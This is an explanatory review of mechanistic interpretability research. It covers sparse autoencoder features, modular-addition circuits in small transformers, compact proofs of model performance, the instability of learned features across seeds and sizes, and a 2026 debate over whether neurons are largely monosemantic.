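Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the script test was 0.74. If both were yes-or-no measures, a correlation of 0.74 and a specificity of 81% would imply a sensitivity of about 68%. This estimate is rough because the measured correlation also depends on how strongly the feature is active. The correlation also depends on the accuracy of the script test. For a feature that responds to DNA sequences, the corresponding test missed sequences with spaces or punctuation that the feature detected.

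The feature's effects on the output fit its label. Because the model has only one layer, the feature acts on the token scores almost directly, and it mainly promotes tokens that form Arabic characters. When the researchers ablated it, the model got worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens, and the predictions that improved were of punctuation that other scripts also use. When they prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed activation, the model's continuation changed to fit the label.

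A search through individual neurons would almost certainly have missed the feature. Only one neuron had any Arabic-script text among its 20 strongest examples, and only one of those examples was in Arabic script, while 18 were in English. The SAE feature draws on many neurons, 27 of which have a weight of at least 0.1 in its direction. The neuron whose activation tracked the feature most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

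The researchers then trained a second model on the same data from a different random starting point, and trained an SAE on its activations. The most similar feature in that SAE had a correlation of 0.91 with the original and also responded to Arabic script. The feature is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, though the two models shared their data, design and method of analysis.

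The study gives strong evidence about the feature's inputs and effects, but little about how the attention block and the 512 neurons compute it. Bricken and colleagues did not set out to prove any claims about that computation. The feature's role is also only partly clear, because other features handle some of the same text. They chose this feature because it was easy to test. A feature for fantasy games, one of their examples, would be much harder to check with a simple formula.

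### How a small network adds with waves

The modular addition studies come closest to covering all inputs. Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112, going back to 0 after 112. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can record every activation on each one.

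The network trained on 30% of these inputs. It first memorised them while failing on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data, it could answer nearly all of those too. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

The trained network places the numbers around several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents it by cos(wa) and sin(wa). The attention block and the MLP then produce the cosine and sine for the angle of the sum:

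cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, the output weights combine these two values into

cos(w(a + b − c))

This wave reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. A single wave would make the right answer hard to pick out. With k = 1, for example, the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we add these five waves with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the next number scores about −2, because the waves all peak together only at the right answer.

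This account fit the real network very closely. The matrix that turns neuron activations into token scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The predicted waves explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations along these directions, and the five-wave formula explained 95% of the variance in the final scores. Replacing the real scores with the formula's lowered the network's loss. Ablating the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while ablating the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

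Researchers know what activates these ten features, how they affect the output, and what role they play on every possible input. But the formulas for the sum multiply waves, such as cos(wa) and cos(wb), and it isn't obvious how a layer of ReLU neurons does that. Nanda and colleagues showed that the right waves were present in the MLP's activations but did not explain how its neurons produce them.

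### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also use the same circles to add in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of small transformer to add numbers from 0 to 58. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, meaning an attention pattern that did not change with the numbers. Both arranged the numbers in circles. The network with ordinary attention added the angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described, and Zhong and colleagues call this the clock method.

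The network with constant attention used the "pizza" method, which averages the two points on the circle to give a point inside it. On an ordinary clock face, 10 + 3, 11 + 2 and 12 + 1 all give 1, and the midpoints of these three pairs lie on one straight line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint. This requires only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute easily because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

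The pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, though the sums are 8 and 10. The formulas for the two methods' scores reflect this difference:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The additional factor in the pizza formula is 1 when the two numbers are equal and close to 0 when they are nearly opposite on the circle. It doesn't depend on c, so on a single circle, both formulas give the highest score to the same answer unless the factor is zero. A test that only checked the predicted answer would often fail to distinguish the two formulas.

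To tell the two methods apart, the researchers removed all but one circle from the embeddings. In the network with constant attention, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for certain differences between the two numbers, as the pizza formula predicts. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in this network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. With three circles, accuracy rose to 91.4%, because pairs of numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others.

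A formula can reach a 75% fit and still describe the wrong mechanism. Someone who found the circles in this network, recognised their frequencies and assumed the published explanation applied would have made this mistake.

Zhong and colleagues also found circles that hardly mattered. The network with constant attention had six circles, but three were enough for an accuracy of 99.7%, while the other three alone gave only 16.7%. The researchers suspect that the weaker circles helped early in training and lost their importance later. These circles were still easy to see in the embeddings, so a clear pattern in a network's representations can contribute very little to its current output.

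### What the middle layer does

Zhong and colleagues described the output of the MLP in the constant-attention network by running the MLP on every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip et al., 2024) objects that this becomes impossible when there are many possible inputs, and gives little insight even when it is possible. A complete table of inputs and outputs predicts everything the layer does but is no simpler than the layer itself.

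Yip and colleagues found that the layer performs numerical integration, estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Researchers had previously considered other methods, such as multiplying two numbers by approximating squares, since xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

We can see how this works in an idealised version. Give each neuron a phase φ, which shifts its wave around the circle, and let its activation be

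ReLU( (cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)) / 2 )

Now let the neuron contribute to the score for answer c with a weight of cos(wc + 2φ). Each neuron's contribution is the height of one rectangle, and the spacing between phases is its width. With many neurons whose phases are evenly spread, the total area approaches

⅔ × |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the pizza formula multiplied by a constant.

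A few neurons are enough to estimate the area fairly well. With a = b = c = 0 and 12 neurons whose phases are 30 degrees apart, five neurons are active. The neuron with a phase of 0 contributes 1 × 1, the two at ±30 degrees contribute 0.87 × 0.5 each, and the two at ±60 degrees contribute 0.5 × (−0.5) each, for a total of about 1.37. Multiplying by the spacing, π/6, gives 0.72, compared with the exact area of 0.67. With 24 neurons, the estimate is 0.68.

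This would be very hard to discover by studying one neuron at a time. We could perfectly describe which inputs activate a neuron, including its frequency and phase, and measure its effect on every answer. But its contribution makes sense only as one of many rectangles and depends on the other neurons having the right phases, so a list of 12 accurate neuron labels would not include addition.

Nanda and colleagues had therefore identified the important features correctly before anyone could explain how the MLP computed them. In the constant-attention networks, the same circles supported a different mechanism. Researchers can thus identify a feature correctly without knowing how the network computes or uses it. Even without that explanation, the original work predicted the effects of ablating frequencies and helped to explain grokking. Knowing the mechanism allows further predictions, for example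 about which pairs of numbers a network with only one circle will get wrong.

Researchers are still studying this task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single method behind the different mechanisms, and notes that simple MLPs learn many more frequencies than one-layer transformers do. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies exactly how two-layer networks use these waves to add, and why training produces them. Such questions remained open three years later for a task with a few thousand inputs, which gives some idea of how hard a full explanation is.

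### Compact proofs

If a table of all inputs is too long to count as understanding, we need a way to measure how much shorter an explanation is than the table. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proposed using the explanation to prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy. A good explanation should allow a proof that takes little computation and guarantees an accuracy close to the real one.

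*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general procedure. Researchers turn their explanation into a program that takes the network's weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. This guarantee has to hold even in the worst case, so any part of the network that the explanation leaves out lowers the minimum.

Gross and colleagues tested this on one-layer, attention-only transformers that output the largest of several numbers. Suppose the input is four numbers, each from 0 to 63. One way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the network works.

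Suppose we think the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. From the weights, we can calculate how far ahead copying puts the right answer and how much the other numbers could reduce that lead. If the lead is always at least 3 points and the other numbers can never reduce it by more than 2, the network must be right on all 16.8 million inputs, and we didn't need to run any of them. If they could reduce it by 4 points, this proof would fail for some inputs even if the network got them right.

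In the experiments, more understanding did produce shorter proofs. The guaranteed accuracy also measured how faithful the explanation was, because a description that misses something important usually leaves a large possible error. It would therefore reveal omissions that a high score for variance explained can hide, since a formula may fit most of the data but miss what matters on some inputs.

The main difficulty was small errors with no clear structure. Suppose ten small effects each change a score by up to 0.5 in either direction. They will usually partly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for a total change of 5, which would wipe out a lead of 3. The researchers suggested that guarantees for typical inputs might work better than guarantees for the worst case. They also couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof about what attention copies, and the proofs produced no really new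 insights about the network.

Compact proofs also measure understanding of a task rather than of one feature. A proof could be short because the researchers understand a few important features well, even if it includes almost nothing about the others. But unlike the usual tests, this method penalizes explanations that are as long as the thing they explain.

### Features in larger models

For large language models, no published study appears to explain a feature as completely as the modular addition studies do. One obstacle is the number of inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens, so researchers cannot test them all to record everything a feature does.

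The feature closest to being completely explained is probably the one Ameisen and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Researchers know its activation on every sum in one format, but they know its computation only through a transcoder and with attention held fixed. Its activations on those sums also don't show what it does in other text.

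Some methods from smaller networks could help fill these gaps. Researchers could try to set the weights for such a feature by hand, as Cammarata and colleagues did for curves, and check whether the model still adds correctly when the handmade version replaces the original. A compact proof would also have to show that the rest of the model can't interfere with the feature. In a model with many layers, the small errors that troubled Gross and colleagues could add up in far more places.

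## Do learned features belong to the network or to the method that finds them?

Most of what researchers know about features in large models comes from SAEs and transcoders. Each SAE or transcoder has its own size, training objective and random starting weights. A feature it learns may match something the model uses in its computation, or it may only be a convenient way to compress the activations. In the second case, even an accurate label can explain the SAE instead of the model.

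*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Testing a description takes the parts as given, so it can't reveal a bad split. To find one, researchers change something that should not matter, such as the SAE's size or its random starting weights, and check whether the features stay the same.

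### Splitting and absorption

Researchers choose how many features an SAE has, and the features change with that choice. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, three features replaced it: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes plain text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Anyone who wants a single "starts with L" feature can combine the two.

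Other features have gaps that are harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and recorded its activations on the word itself. One feature seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (which this report calls specificity) and recall (sensitivity), was 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", even though the model could spell the word and a simple classifier could identify its first letter from the same activations. Another feature, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead.

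The "short" feature carried the missing information. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the classifier's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much along that direction. Ablating it damaged the model's answer far more than ablating any other feature. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, ablating it had no significant effect.

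The sparsity penalty explains the gap. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "short" has the direction (0, 1), so the word "short" produces the activation (1, 1). An SAE with these two features reconstructs it by activating both at 1, for a total of 2. If the SAE instead learns the direction (0.71, 0.71) for "short", it can reconstruct (1, 1) with that feature alone, at an activation of 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a lower total activation and therefore a lower penalty. The "starts with S" feature then has to be inactive on "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would include the "starts with S" direction twice.

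Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and they reproduced it with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but it learned the same kind of gap when one could occur only together with another.

For "short", the gap comes from the SAE, because the model still represents the first letter and uses it to spell the word. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. Their measure counts only cases where one feature takes over completely from another, so it probably underestimates how much absorption occurs.

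### No dictionary size gives basic units

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find a network's basic units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that such units would have to be unique, complete and atomic (not made up of simpler units). They tested whether SAE features are complete and atomic, mainly using GPT-2 Small SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features.

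One test of completeness was to add features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the smaller SAE had missed something, and if it got worse, the smaller SAE already covered the same information and the reconstruction now included it twice. Features that improved the reconstruction tended to have a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller SAE. In an SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE half its size, including a feature for the phrase "make sure".

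To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE. The new SAE reconstructed each of the 49,152 directions from an average of four out of 2,304 simpler ones. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of the simpler features, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

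The sparsity penalty can produce such compounds too. If a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, an SAE needs six features to describe them, and two of these are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn all nine combinations and describe the blue square with one active feature.

These results don't show that "science" and "Germany" are the basic units. The simpler features explained only about 55% of the variance in the original directions, and they came from another SAE that was also trained to give sparse descriptions. The network might also use the Einstein direction as a single unit in some computations, even if it overlaps with the Germany direction. But if SAEs of different sizes give different units, we can't tell from size alone which units the network uses. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

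### Different seeds, different features

An SAE's random starting weights depend on a number called the seed. If training always found the same list of features, changing the seed would change only their order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two SAEs with different seeds, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

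Features were matched one to one to maximize the overall similarity of their directions. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features met this test. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, only 30% did. Even when nine SAEs were trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

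Many of the unshared features had good labels. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on a detection test. Its partner in the other SAE activated on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Someone who saw only one SAE would have had no reason to suspect that its features depended on the seed.

The overlap depends on how researchers train the SAE. It fell as they added features and rose with longer training. It was also higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations on each input. Earlier work, including *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), found that more than 90% of features recurred in GPT-2, possibly because the earlier SAEs used ReLU and had fewer features.

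Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied which features recur. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few features were near this average. Many recurred in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. (The 75% isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures, because the models, SAE sizes and matching rules differ.)

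Removing stable features, which recurred in at least 95% of SAEs, damaged the model's predictions much more than removing unstable features, which recurred in at most 5%. This was true even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, because the unstable features were active less than half as often. Of the labels for unstable features, 39% mentioned a substring (a piece of a word), compared with 11% for stable features.

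Unstable features may still describe something real. Although they rarely recurred individually, the unstable features of different SAEs together covered much the same part of activation space. For example, one SAE might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns these:

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

Each set consists of three perpendicular unit vectors, and both sets span the same space. But the highest cosine similarity between vectors from different sets is 2/3, just below the threshold of 0.7. All three features from either SAE would therefore count as missing from the other, even though both SAEs had found the same space.

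Researchers can also make dictionaries more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, kept those most likely to recur, and briefly trained a new SAE that started from them. The new SAE reconstructed its inputs nearly as well as an ordinary SAE.

Song and colleagues (2026) have also studied whether features recur across dictionaries. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that recurrence alone does not confirm what a feature means. SAEs with different seeds share their data and training objective, so they can share errors. For example, the gap in the "starts with S" feature lowers the penalty whatever the seed.

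### Random networks and random directions

Another check is to apply an SAE to a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers with the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on the resulting activations and labelled 100 features from each SAE. A judge then used each label to decide whether the highlighted tokens in a text were the ones that activated the feature.

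In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the scores for the random and trained networks largely overlapped. In a control experiment, the researchers gave every token a new random list of numbers each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests that many of the good labels reflect regularities in the text. In a random network, the word "bridge" still enters as the same list of numbers each time, and random weights turn it into another list that is specific to the word. An SAE can learn that direction, and "the word bridge" would be an accurate label. More generally, suppose an activation is a sum of two directions, x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂. Multiplying it by any matrix W gives

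Wx = f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂)

The result is again a sum of two directions with the same feature activations. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make activations sparser than their inputs, and left open which effect matters more.

So a high average label score is not evidence that the network learned the features. This doesn't mean that trained networks have no learned features, and Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. The label scores of trained and random networks also differed more in smaller models. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

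In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, the decoder directions kept their random starting values. In another, the encoder directions kept theirs, so training could adjust only the decoder and the threshold at which each feature became active. In the "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

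On Gemma-2-2B, the soft-frozen SAE's labels scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE's. The two SAEs did equally well on a test of causal editing, which checks, for example, whether changing some features can switch the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan while its answer for the language spoken there stays French.

The fully frozen versions did worse. With random decoder directions, the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. In another SAE design, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the labels scored above 0.7.

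The soft-frozen result is less surprising than it may seem, because the limit of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning. Let r be a feature's random starting direction and t a perpendicular direction that would be useful. The feature can then move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6t

which still satisfies the limit but has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with t. In this model's 2,304-dimensional activation space, the similarity between two random directions is typically only about 0.02. A soft-frozen feature can therefore be strongly aligned with something in the model.

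These experiments show that partly random directions can score as well as learned ones on such tests, so a good score doesn't prove that an SAE has found the right directions. The fully frozen versions usually scored lower, though, so the experiments don't show that learning the directions makes no difference.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, and the researchers gave the SAEs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the true features, and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

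Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the true features, even when such features exist. TopK did recover 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. The number of activations it keeps per input also matters, and nobody knows the right number for a real language model. In another artificial test, which Lamsiyah and colleagues attribute to Chen and colleagues, TopK recovered 98.4% of the features when it kept 20 activations per input but only 23.4% when it kept 50.

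### Features that need more than one direction

An SAE represents each feature as a single direction, but some properties may need several. Leask and colleagues mention a 2024 finding by Engels and colleagues that a group of SAE features in GPT-2 reconstructs the activations for weekday names, and that these reconstructions form a cycle.

In an idealised version, the days are evenly spaced around a circle. Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43), and so on. An SAE can learn one direction for each day, with an activation of 1 on that day and zero on the others. If it learned four directions, pointing right, left, up and down, Tuesday would need activations of 0.62 and 0.78. These add up to 1.40, so the sparsity penalty is lower with seven separate features.

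All seven labels could have perfect specificity and sensitivity and still leave out the order of the days. A network could use this order to calculate which day comes two days later, by rotating each point by two sevenths of a full turn:

(x, y) → (−0.22x − 0.97y, 0.97x − 0.22y)

For Tuesday, this gives approximately (−0.90, 0.43), which is Thursday. The same rule works for every day, much as the modular addition networks used rotations to compute sums. Someone who treated the days as seven separate features would need seven connections to describe the rule (Monday to Wednesday, Tuesday to Thursday, and so on) and might not notice that all seven are the same operation.

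Properties with several dimensions could also explain some of the differences between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Bhalla and colleagues' argument that an SAE can describe such a property with several equally valid sets of directions, so we should expect different runs to find different sets.

A circle in the activations does not prove that the network uses it to calculate. To test this, researchers could rotate the activation for Tuesday by a seventh of a turn and check whether the network answers as if the day were Wednesday. If it doesn't, the circle may only reflect patterns in the text the network processes, such as a tendency for neighbouring days to appear in similar contexts.

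### Structure in the data and in the computation

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue that activations reflect the data as well as the network's computation, so any method based only on activations, such as a sparse autoencoder, can find patterns that the network doesn't use.

Suppose a network represents colour along one axis and shape along another, and its later layers use the two separately. One collection of images contains many blue squares and few blue circles, and another contains the reverse. An SAE trained on the first collection might learn a "blue square" feature, and one trained on the second might learn "blue circle", although the network's weights are the same in both cases. The features would reflect which colours and shapes often occur together in the images, even though the network has no mechanism specific to blue squares.

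This problem is more serious the more often patterns in the data differ from those in the computation. Networks learn from data, so if a combination such as "blue square" is common and helps with prediction, training may well produce weights that handle it specifically, and it could then be a real part of the computation. We can't determine whether it is from the activations alone, which is one reason to start from the weights, as parameter decomposition does. Transcoders partly address the problem by modeling a layer's computation, but they still depend on a sparsity penalty and a choice of data.

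### Recurrence, causal tests and useful descriptions

Some learned features recur in separately trained models, as the Arabic-script feature did. This is stronger evidence that features belong to the network than recurrence across SAEs for one model, because the models' own weights also differ. But both models learned from the same text, so the feature might reflect that text.

A random network helps to assess this possibility. If its token vectors are random too, tokens in Arabic script are not especially similar to one another, so an SAE would be unlikely to group them under one direction the way the original feature does. The Arabic-script feature is therefore better evidence of learning than a feature for a single word.

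Another reply is that causal tests act on the network itself. If ablating a direction changes the output, the network is sensitive to that direction, however researchers found it. But this doesn't make the direction one of the network's units. The soft-frozen SAEs did well on an editing test even though their directions were partly random. Korznikov and colleagues therefore suggest comparing every new kind of SAE with their randomised versions. Clearly beating those versions would be better evidence that an SAE has learned real features.

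Causal tests can also correct a dictionary's mistakes. Chanin and colleagues removed one component from the "short" feature and repeated the ablation. They found the part of the direction that the model used for spelling, although no single SAE feature represented that part on this word.

Paulo and Belrose take the more modest view that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of what the model uses. A description doesn't have to be unique to be true. We can accurately describe a walk as 3 km east and 4 km north, or as 5 km in a straight line. But if the streets run only east and north, only the first description shows how the walker got there.

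"Einstein" and "a famous German scientist" may both describe the same activation well, so researchers would have to test which description fits the model's computation. They could remove only the "German" component while the model answers questions about Einstein. If later layers use the components separately, the removal should mainly affect questions about his nationality. If they respond to Einstein as a single unit, it should also affect questions about his physics.

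## Does a typical neuron have one describable job?

Researchers turned to SAEs because most neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. An SAE's features can depend on its size and random seed, but neurons are part of the network, so everyone who opens the same model finds the same ones. If a typical neuron had one describable job, researchers could study neurons directly.

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a typical neuron does largely have one describable job. Cammarata helped study the curve detectors and now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. He calls the essay an informal working hypothesis.

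### The cat-and-car neuron

The essay's best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1. *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote in 2020, described it as polysemantic because it responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The LessWrong essay *what are polysemantic neurons* explains that if such a neuron detected a property cats and cars share, such as sleekness, it should also respond to other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. According to that essay, researchers had tested this on similar neurons and found that only cats and cars activated them.

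Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. In an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, he says he had seen the neuron's grid of images hundreds of times, but the answer seemed obvious when he spent a few seconds asking what one thing they might all show.

Several other images fit this label. V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate the neuron, while rounded shapes lower its activation, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't activate it.

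These extra images matter because it is easy to find something that two groups have in common. If each property applies to 1 in 100 kinds of object, a given property has a 1 in 10,000 chance of applying to two unrelated kinds. Someone who considers 50,000 properties would then expect about five to fit both cats and cars by coincidence. But a coincidental property would give us no reason to expect the neuron to respond to pool tables. The pool table is good evidence for the V shape if Cammarata tried it because it has a V-shaped corner. It is weaker evidence for the V shape if he found it among the images that activate the neuron, but it is still evidence that the neuron responds to more than cats and cars.

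Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. HeadTopics reports that the new version clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. It is still unclear how much of the response depends on the V alone. Suppose a cat's face gives an activation of 10, the same face with its V-shaped outline hidden gives 3, and a plain drawing of a V gives 2. The V would then be necessary for a strong response but far from sufficient. Researchers could test this the way they tested the curve detectors, with drawings of Vs at many angles and orientations.

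### Recursive generalization

Cammarata proposes that so many neurons seem polysemantic because of what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing starts responding to related things, and then to things related to those. One language model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the trained neuron would probably call it polysemantic.

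Superposition can also make one neuron respond to several things, but those things may have nothing in common except that they rarely occur together. Many combinations would work almost equally well, so knowing one thing that activates a neuron tells us almost nothing about the others. Under recursive generalization, by contrast, things share a neuron because the network treats them as similar.

The two explanations make different predictions about networks with fewer neurons. Superposition predicts that more neurons will respond to mixtures of unrelated things. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones had broader neurons instead. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had neurons for specific cars.

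He thinks the original network's later layers are confusing mainly because of its architecture. When he changed the architecture but kept the network's size and training data the same, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

Cammarata also rejects a circuit that he and Olah had used as evidence for superposition. The network seemed to spread a car feature across several dog neurons, and later neurons seemed to recover it. He now says that no later neuron uses this combination of dog neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the structure needed to support the claim.

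Even a network with exactly one job per neuron can have superposition elsewhere. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, all of which write to a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions, so their output directions have to overlap whatever the neurons' jobs are.

Recursive generalization also needs evidence from training, because a short chain of associations can connect almost any two things. For example, "boat" leads to "river bank" and "bank" leads to "mortgage", which can make a neuron for boats and mortgages seem to make sense. Researchers who have saved copies of the network at different stages of training can check whether the neuron picked up its meanings in that order. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow in this way and that the pattern has held everywhere he has looked. Researchers could also train the same network from several random starting points. Related groups of meanings should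 tend to recur, while arbitrary mixtures should differ from run to run.

Even when a neuron's history is well documented, its activation can be ambiguous. If the "iy" neuron is active, the text might contain those letters or be about home repairs.

### Neurons, poles and percentages

Cammarata's main estimate for language models counts poles instead of neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. ReLU neurons can't have negative activations, but many newer language models calculate each neuron's activation from two readings of its input x:

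activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If g · x is 4, SiLU gives about 3.9. The activation is this value times u · x, so it is about 7.9 if u · x is 2 and about −7.9 if u · x is −2. The neuron multiplies a fixed direction by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Positive and negative activations therefore push the stream in opposite directions, and each can have its own job.

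In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. For GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times reports an estimate that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons have just one main meaning.

A neuron may have two jobs even if each of its poles has only one. If 90% of poles have one job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have one job each in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons. Many of these neurons would have a different job at each pole, unless one pole is rarely active.

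The essay contrasts its estimates with OpenAI's 2023 labelling project, which found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. The unit has changed from neurons to poles, the model is much newer, and the tools are much better than the GPT-4 of 2023. The standard has also changed, from how well a label predicts activations to whether a neuron or pole has one main job, with related offshoots allowed.

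The new estimate for GPT-2 XL is easier to compare with the old one because the network is the same. The sampling error is small, about 4 percentage points either way for 500 neurons. But the rise from 1.7% to 70% could come from better labels, a more lenient standard, or both. Researchers could find out which by scoring the new labels for the same 500 neurons with the 2023 method.

### How loose is "one job"?

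Neel Nanda, who worked on the modular addition study and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture. IBTimes UK reports that he considers the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and thinks several of its examples still look polysemantic.

Other researchers were also reserved. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Mowshowitz quotes a post saying that some interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought it was merely "fine". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, responded with a critical parable, according to IBTimes UK. Mowshowitz thinks the essay made him slightly less pessimistic.

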